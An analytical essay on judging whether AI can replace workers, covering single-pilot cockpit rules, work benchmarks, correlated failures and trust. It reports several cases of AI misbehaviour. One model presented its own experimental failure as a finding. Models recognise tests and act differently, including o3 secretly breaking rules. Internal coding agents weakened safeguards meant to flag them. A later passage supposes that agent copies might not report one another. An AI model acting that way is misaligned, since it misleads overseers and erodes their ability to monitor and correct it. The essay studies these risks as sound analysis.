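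Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but they did not show that the plan is more dangerous. They could not judge how well several planned systems would work because the manufacturers had not given them details, and few pilots took part in one of the experiments. But a manufacturer that wants to remove a pilot should have to provide the evidence, so missing information is a good reason not to approve the plan yet.

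### What the study did not add up

The researchers examined the second pilot's functions one by one, which comes close to the every-measure standard. They did not calculate whether the plan would reduce the total number of accidents. Most fatal accidents happen around take-off and landing, so it might do so if pilots who had slept during the cruise made fewer mistakes on landing. Rutten and colleagues expect pilots to have more opportunities for rest but could not tell whether they would be less tired.

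In a European Cockpit Association survey of some 7,200 European pilots, nearly 77% reported "microsleeps" in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, and Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, both report this finding from the association, which is a pilots' group. Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. Even so, the human baseline is clearly a two-person crew that is not always alert.

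Both sides can use this result. If one of two pilots falls asleep, the other is probably awake, but nobody would notice if a lone pilot fell asleep. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and some pilots thought they had briefly slept. But two pilots who never get a proper rest may both be exhausted when they land.

Whether the plan is an overall gain therefore depends on which flights it changes. On an overnight flight that now has two pilots, it would add real rest. On a longer flight with three or four pilots, the crew can already take turns sleeping while two people stay at the controls. Cutting that crew to two would remove this safeguard and might not give anyone more sleep. To show an overall gain, an airline should compare the plan with the crew it would replace.

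### Unions, manufacturers and regulators

Pilots' unions reject the idea that better technology could justify removing a pilot. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, told ICAO's assembly that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot make up for a missing pilot without reducing safety. The EASA study does not support a claim that strong, because Rutten and colleagues found only that nobody has yet shown equal safety.

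In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign. In the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Sara Nelson, who leads an American flight attendants' union, says that "one pilot means no backup" and calls the proposals cost-cutting. Some airlines support the manufacturers. Unions also have jobs to protect, but the EASA study found no adequate replacement for the functions they list, such as checking each other's work and taking over from a sick colleague.

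The savings are less certain than either side suggests. The plan is meant to reduce the number of pilots on long flights. But Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit unless regulators also extend the hours a crew may work, and they found no sign that regulators intend to.

In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors pilots and lightens their work, and to prove its benefits on flights with two pilots first. None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) is about smaller crews. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects that projects such as Airbus's DragonFly may stay at the research stage for years.

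EASA's approach of introducing the new equipment before allowing smaller crews makes sense under either standard. Passengers benefit from the equipment immediately, and regulators can see how often it misses a sleeping pilot while another pilot is there to notice. Delaying smaller crews would lead to more deaths only if those crews were safer, and there is little evidence of that so far.

### Forty years of exemptions

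The United States has allowed some aircraft designed for two pilots to fly with one, though without an AI to replace the second pilot. In 1984 the FAA first exempted certain Cessna Citation business jets from the two-pilot rule if their pilots had special training and checks. It withdrew the exemptions in September 2026.

According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the agency originally reasoned that no data specifically showed that flying with one pilot was less safe. It mistook a lack of evidence for proof of equal safety. EASA, by contrast, now requires evidence of equal safety before it changes the rule.

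The FAA's case for withdrawal has weaknesses too. The agency found that over 18 years the exempted jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as similar Cessnas also flown by one pilot. That comparison can't show what a second pilot adds, because neither group had one. The FAA also measured accidents per aircraft instead of per flight hour. If each exempted jet flew twice as many hours, the two groups would have had about the same accident rate per hour.

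In AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026), FAA head Bryan Bedford gives a more relevant comparison, saying that the accident record for exempted single-pilot flights was more than twice that for two-pilot flights. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that owners' and pilots' groups want to see the data. They also object that the decision punishes pilots who followed the rules.

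The FAA's other, stronger reason was that it found incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of simulator and falsified checks. Of the 14 exempted training providers of one type, 13 lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. Equal safety had depended on providers meeting the conditions of their exemptions, and for years the FAA did not notice that many were ignoring those conditions. An employer who replaces a worker with an AI on condition that someone checks a sample of its decisions could likewise fail to notice that the checks aren't being done.

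### What other employers can borrow

The most useful part of the EASA study to copy is its list of functions. Suppose a hospital wants software to replace the second pharmacist on the night shift. She checks every prescription, answers calls from the wards, notices when her colleague is too tired to work safely, and takes over if he falls ill. The obvious test, running the software on stored prescriptions, would measure only how many wrong doses it catches.

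Separate limits for separate hazards also work outside aviation. The hospital could tolerate a misspelt label far more often than a fatal overdose. It probably cannot measure a rate of one in a billion, but it can copy the ban on single failures by making sure that no single mistake, by a person or the software, is enough to kill a patient. It can check this without statistics, by carefully working through what would happen after each mistake.

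Reporting a near miss is a small burden compared with an accident. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and controllers, who get some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. A hospital could do the same for errors that staff catch before they reach a patient. Somebody also has to act on the reports quickly, as the Japanese near miss shows.

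Other parts of the aviation model are harder to apply to AI. Engineers can calculate the risk that a pump will fail because pumps wear out in known ways at known rates. A program that has learned from examples may fail on an input that nobody thought to test, and a backup copy will fail on the same input. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is working on requirements for particular uses of AI in aviation.

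Airliner designs also change slowly and may stay in service for decades, so experience with them remains useful, whereas a software company may replace its AI several times a year. The FAA had 18 years of Citation accidents to examine, and pilots still dispute what they show. An employer that has used an AI for six months will have much less evidence, some of it about a version that no longer exists.

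## General-purpose AI in human jobs

A collision-avoidance system has one task, which engineers can simulate millions of times. A general-purpose AI such as Claude or GPT may both draft contracts and plan experiments, so an employer who wants to replace someone with it has to judge a much wider range of work. The AI's results vary so much from task to task that it often meets the overall standard but fails the every-measure standard.

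### Good at one task, poor at the next

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps on their own, succeed far more often at some of the tasks the company's researchers give them than at others, a pattern it calls a "jagged frontier". From August to mid-October 2026, agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, by the same measure, agents in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

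These figures have no human baseline. Researchers would also fail at some of these tasks, but nobody has published how many. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed what they delegate. If staff now keep the difficult tasks for themselves, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved, much as the hospital's AI looked good because it received the easy scans.

Models also differ in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and, of those a model fails to answer correctly, calculates the percentage it guessed at. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In October the firm had measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

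A model can know more and still be a worse source of answers. Suppose one model knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest, so it gives about 24 wrong answers. Another knows only 50 but guesses wrong on 4% of the rest, so it gives two. The first gives ten more right answers and 22 more wrong ones. A quiz team would choose the first, but a law firm that has to check every citation would probably choose the second, because a wrong answer there easily does more than half as much harm as a right one does good.

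A new version of a model can be better overall but worse at a particular task. GPT-6.2 Sol scores two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index, but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, because it more often leaves out key facts. An employer who required updates to beat the old version on every measure would reject this one. Rival models can differ in the same way. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 points to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

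### What benchmarks count as good enough

In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals wrote and completed the tasks. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared each human result with an AI's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* now advertises professional work that meets industry standards.

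GDPval applies the overall standard to each task. A grader who prefers the AI's brief may have decided that its clear structure makes up for a missing precedent, but the grader does not state how much weight each received. The tasks also come with the files and instructions needed to complete them, so the score does not measure how well the AI works out what the client wants, which is a large part of many jobs.

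The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game design and data analysis. Evaluators ask whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the first tests passed on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 passed on 1.7%. At around the same time, GPT-5 won or tied about 40% of comparisons on GDPval. Both benchmarks use an overall judgement, but the index applies it to a whole project, so one corrupted file or unfinished drawing can make an otherwise good project fail. In almost half of the failures, the quality was below a professional standard. Those models are now more than a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the gap between the two benchmarks shows how much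 the results depend on the unit of work being judged.

The research institute Epoch AI came closer to an every-measure test when it tried to automate its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the employee standard either (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

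Epoch's test may be stricter than a comparison with real employees, because people also hand in drafts that someone has to revise. But its examples show why 65% is not nearly good enough. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced none. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A manager who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, however many other requirements it met.

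| Benchmark | What counts as success | Result | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | 83% of comparisons (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | Overall, for each task |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the AI's work as at least as good | 2.5% of projects (best agent, October 2025) | Overall, for each project |
| Epoch's staff tasks | The work meets every requirement for an employee | No task fully met; 65% of requirements on average (October 2026) | Every-measure, roughly |

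Other tests of professional work give very different scores. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scores 75.5% on tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take people several hours. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers finance, law and nine other fields, such as chip design, and the best model scored 12% at launch. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which agents must complete a nine-hour day while following an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. To use any of these scores in deciding whether to replace workers, an employer would need to know how people would score on the same tasks.

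### Rare disasters in a win rate

A win rate measures how often the AI does better, but not by how much. Suppose an accountancy firm compares an AI's reports with an accountant's in 100 cases. The AI's report is worth €50 more in 83 cases and €50 less in 16. In the remaining case, the AI overlooks a tax deadline, which costs the client €100,000. The AI wins 83% of the time, but its reports leave the firm's clients €96,650 worse off in total than the accountant's would. The win rate would still be 83% if the AI had lost that last case because of a spelling mistake.

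A win rate is a poor version of the overall standard because it gives every loss the same weight. GDPval partly dealt with this by asking experts how serious GPT-5's failures were. They rated about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost roughly three in five comparisons, that is nearly two catastrophic failures per 100 tasks. A model that wins far more often may have fewer of these failures, or it may just write better reports on tasks that were never dangerous. Even if a new model had no catastrophic failures on OpenAI's 220 public tasks, its true rate could still be as high as 1.4%, by the rule of three.

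The comparison must also include the professionals' own rate of severe errors. An accountant who misses the deadline on one in every 50 reports would be worse than the AI in the example.

### Dividing a job

A job consists of many tasks, and an AI that fails at one can still take over others. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots or language models can do tasks that make up about 80% of American working time, though robots can mostly do so only in limited settings and are cheap enough to compete with people for just 0.3% of tasks. The remaining 20% is highly personal or needs physical skills that robots lack. If most jobs include some of that work, an AI can do most tasks and still be unable to replace most workers.

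In another invented example, an insurer wants to automate its travel claims. The figures are errors per 1,000 claims, and the insurer treats all errors as equally bad.

| Task | Staff | AI | AI does the first two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering details from documents | 30 | 8 | 8 |
| Checking the claim against the policy | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Spotting forged documents | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Helping confused or distressed customers | 10 | 25 | 10 |
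| Total | 77 | 68 | 45 |

An AI that takes the whole job passes the overall standard but fails the every-measure standard. Giving it only the first two tasks passes both standards and produces fewer errors than either the staff or the AI alone. Epoch has divided work this way on a small scale. It removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

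The last column assumes that staff stay as good at their remaining tasks after they lose the others, but they may not. Perhaps they notice forgeries because they type in every receipt and see the same handwriting on receipts from two hotels. If they stop reading the receipts and their missed forgeries rise from 12 to 25, total errors are 58. That is still fewer than before, but the arrangement now fails the every-measure standard. The insurer should therefore test the divided job with real staff instead of adding up scores from separate tests.

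Dividing work between people and AI also creates the task of checking what the AI has done, and the employer gains little if checking takes as long as the original work. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers a field report in which coding agents updated old scientific programs, and much of the researchers' work moved from writing code to verifying results. OpenAI writes in the report that the software's long-term value still depends on people deciding what to build, how to verify it and who will maintain it.

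### Replacing work without copying the worker

Requiring an AI to match every human skill may be the wrong test, because a machine can do the same job differently. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov almost certainly had a better feel for a position, but the computer made up for that by examining about 200 million positions a second. Anyone who required it to match his intuition first would have concluded that it wasn't ready to play him. Likewise, an AI that lacks a good researcher's sense of which experiment will work might compensate by running all of them.

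The measures should be results that matter to someone, such as the number of forged claims paid, rather than the abilities people happen to use to achieve them. A customer who gets the right refund has no reason to care whether the system also has unrelated abilities, such as writing poems.

But a missing skill can matter even if it is rarely needed. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a program that could beat the world's best players. He used a weakness that another computer program had found. The Go program did not respond when he slowly surrounded a large group of its stones. Years of victories had not exposed the flaw, because strong human players had no reason to try such a clumsy plan. An employer whose AI reads messages from fraudsters should expect them to look for similar weaknesses.

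Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to test people and AI as a pair. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that a more accurate AI could make a team's results worse because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. In other work they cite, people who used AI to assess scientific reviews were right 89–96% of the time, which was better than people or AI alone. How people use the AI matters too. Non-experts wrote better when a language model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when it wrote the text for them.

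Because such tests are slow and expensive, Kulveit and colleagues propose testing the AI alone first, then with simulated users, and with real people only when it is close to deployment. They also accept that driverless cars need a test on their own.

Stanford HAI describes a model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which improving an AI sometimes harms a firm, because its staff respond by putting in less effort. The firm may then do better if staff keep the final decision, even where the AI would decide better, because authority gives them a reason to pay attention.

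### Two companies that changed course

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. The company reported that the time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to under two, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. By these figures, the assistant did at least as well as human agents on each of the three measures.

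In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight in its decisions, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It had apparently overlooked how well the AI handled difficult problems, which can have little effect on an average satisfaction score when most questions are simple, and how much customers value being able to talk to someone. The reversal was only partial, as Klarna said later that year that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before.

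Commonwealth Bank of Australia made the more basic mistake of counting the calls its AI took instead of the work left for staff. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which took the dispute to the country's workplace tribunal, said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them.

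Neither case shows how often replacement fails. Successful replacements get less news coverage than failures that force a company to apologise, and a company whose service gets slightly worse may never admit it. But both firms could have found the problem simply by running the AI alongside their existing staff for a few months and counting how much work still reached a person.

### Why tests from cars and clinics may not carry over

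IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, gives one of a few answers to one kind of photograph, so its makers could count its errors. A general-purpose assistant has no fixed set of answers. If it writes a business plan, an expert may need a day to find a mistake, and a second expert may disagree that it is one. Researchers also disagree about which kinds of work a general test should cover. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and leave government and real estate out of their own test because they expect frontier AI to matter less there. That may be a good way to track the best models, but a housing office can't use the results to decide whether to replace its clerks.

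A system can also serve users badly even though graders rate it highly. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's opinion, but a benchmark with automatic grading would miss the problem it describes and might even reward it.

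#### The same mistake everywhere

Unlike human workers, copies of one AI all make the same mistakes, which engineers call a *correlated failure*. Suppose 10,000 offices each employ a payroll clerk who has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure in any year. About ten offices will have a failure each year, and hardly ever more than 25. If all the offices switch to the same AI, which has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a fault that affects every copy, the expected number of failures is still ten a year. But there will be none in most years, and 10,000 in a year when the fault appears.

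Failures that happen at the same time do more harm than the same number of separate failures if harm grows faster than the number of offices affected. For example, banks can lend to the unpaid staff of ten offices, but not so easily to the staff of 10,000. Adding up the expected harm of each failure separately misses this difference.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so buying from several companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. An employer who uses one model to check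 another will therefore catch fewer mistakes than the models' separate error rates suggest.

Errors spread further when later work depends on earlier work. In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical papers by AI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them a day later because a wrong sign had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Mathematicians could find the wrong sign and withdraw the papers, but a wrong assumption in 10,000 companies' accounts would be harder to correct.

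#### When the system suspects a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI model could similarly recognise tests and behave differently during them, even if its developers didn't program it to, because its training data includes a lot of writing about how researchers test AI.

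In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models and people a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models consider the possibility of a test much more often. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

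A 2025 experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change what it does. Extra training reduced the share of tests in which OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness lowered the rate of rule-breaking. So part of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. Running more tests would not solve this problem if the model recognises them, because they would still be weak evidence of what it does when it thinks that nobody is checking.

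#### Losses too large for an average

Suppose an AI that manages a country's electricity grid would save €1 billion a year but could cause a collapse that costs €100 trillion. The savings outweigh the risk only if the chance of collapse is below one in 100,000 a year. By the rule of three, the country would need about 300,000 years without a collapse to confirm this from experience. The decision therefore depends on an estimate of that chance, and it may be wrong if the estimate is too low by a factor of ten.

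The overall standard can in principle include such a loss, but analysts often leave out what they cannot measure, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. After a loss of this size, there would also be nobody to compensate the victims or correct the mistake in the next version. One response is to limit each hazard separately, as regulators do for airliners, but nobody can yet list a language model's hazards and calculate how likely they are.

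### Whether anyone can measure trust

One relevant measure for an AI with access to important systems is whether it would deliberately do harm that its developers did not intend. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, published a review of how well Anthropic had measured this. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend.

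METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

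A low risk does little to reassure an employer if the model is harmless only because it is not very capable. That reassurance weakens as the model improves, and an employer will want to replace skilled people with it once it is capable. The evidence also falls far short of what a non-inferiority test would need, since it includes no margin and no rate for either the AI or people.

Small failures already occur. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The incident shows that a company should count such actions separately from how much code its agents finish. It does not prove that agents are worse than people, who also switch off safeguards that get in their way.

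In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (February 2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer argues that developers could hand over safety research to AI agents once the agents are at least as trustworthy as the human researchers they would replace. The agents would then work on the problems that far more powerful AI might raise, so people would not have to solve them all first.

The proposal sensibly compares the AI with human researchers, who are sometimes careless, ambitious or dishonest. If they keep the work because the AI isn't perfect, the work may be done worse. The proposal also sets a minimum standard for trustworthiness, so brilliant research could not make up for a tendency to sabotage it.

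It is hard to establish that an AI is "at least as" trustworthy as the people it replaces. People trust a colleague partly because of her record over many years, and partly because she could lose her job or go to prison. An AI agent may have existed for only three months, and neither threat clearly applies to it. A research group also contains people who differ, so a dishonest member has to avoid being caught by the others. If a single model does all the work, its copies may share the same flaw and fail to report one another. The fair comparison is between the whole human group and the whole set of agents, and it would have to rely on tests that the agents might recognise as tests. Clymer's threshold seems right in principle, but METR's review suggests that nobody can yet show that an AI has reached it.

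### Staff who can refuse

Human workers can also refuse to help someone seize power illegally, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone attempting this has so far needed soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some soldiers and commanders held back from removing members of parliament by force. The members met and voted to lift martial law within hours.

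In a normal year, an official who would refuse an unlawful order processes as many forms as one who would obey it, so measures of output don't show the difference. A government that compared officials with an AI on speed, accuracy and cost could find the AI better on every measure, yet lose an important protection against unlawful orders by replacing the officials.

The size of the loss depends on how many people must agree. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 officials, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If 100 copies of one AI do the same work, and they all respond alike with a 5% chance of refusing, the order goes through 95% of the time. Whoever controls the AI might also be able to retrain it until it obeys, whereas a leader would have to persuade or replace the officials one at a time.

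This calculation overstates the protection that human staff provide. Officials watch what their colleagues do, so their refusals are not independent, and many have carried out terrible orders in the past. A well-designed AI might refuse more reliably. Governments could require this, test for it, and make sure that no single office can change the system's instructions. Until such protections exist and work, replacing soldiers, police officers or tax officials involves a risk that replacing translators does not. One precaution is to keep people in the positions where a refusal would stop an illegal order, even if an AI would do their everyday work better.

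### What demanding superiority everywhere would cost

The strongest objection to the every-measure standard is that it would keep useful AI out of the workplace for years. Current systems are so uneven that by the time one is no worse than people at its weakest task, it will probably be far better at most others. People who could have benefited from those strengths sooner would have had to wait, and the delay would harm some of them, as it does on the roads.

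People already find uneven systems very useful. OpenAI's agents fail at three in four tasks that involve writing the code to run its models. Yet in a company survey of 101 people, described by The Rundown AI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, so the exact figure means little. But the respondents valued the agents highly despite seeing their mistakes every day, and the same company's researchers complain about the agents' poor judgement.

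Human errors also do a lot of harm that seems normal because it is familiar. By one 2023 estimate, 795,000 Americans die or become permanently disabled each year because of a wrong or late diagnosis. An AI that prevented a tenth of these cases but caused 5,000 new ones of another kind would spare a net 74,500 people a year, but the every-measure standard could reject it. In other fields, as in eye screening, there may be no human available to do the work. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little or no legal help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant who faces eviction without a lawyer may be better off with an AI that is worse than a good lawyer in several respects.

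Defenders of the every-measure standard can reply that dividing the job would secure many of these benefits. The insurer gained more by giving the AI two tasks than by giving it all four. But dividing a job requires enough skilled people to do the rest, and the tenant has none. Keeping staff for the few tasks they still do better also costs money, and an employer may reasonably decide that slightly friendlier phone calls don't justify a salary.

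The objection is weaker for disasters and for the abuse of power. A tenant can compare an AI's advice with no advice, and a mistake in her case affects only that case. But if an AI runs a country's police, a mistake may affect everyone there, including people who gained nothing from the change.
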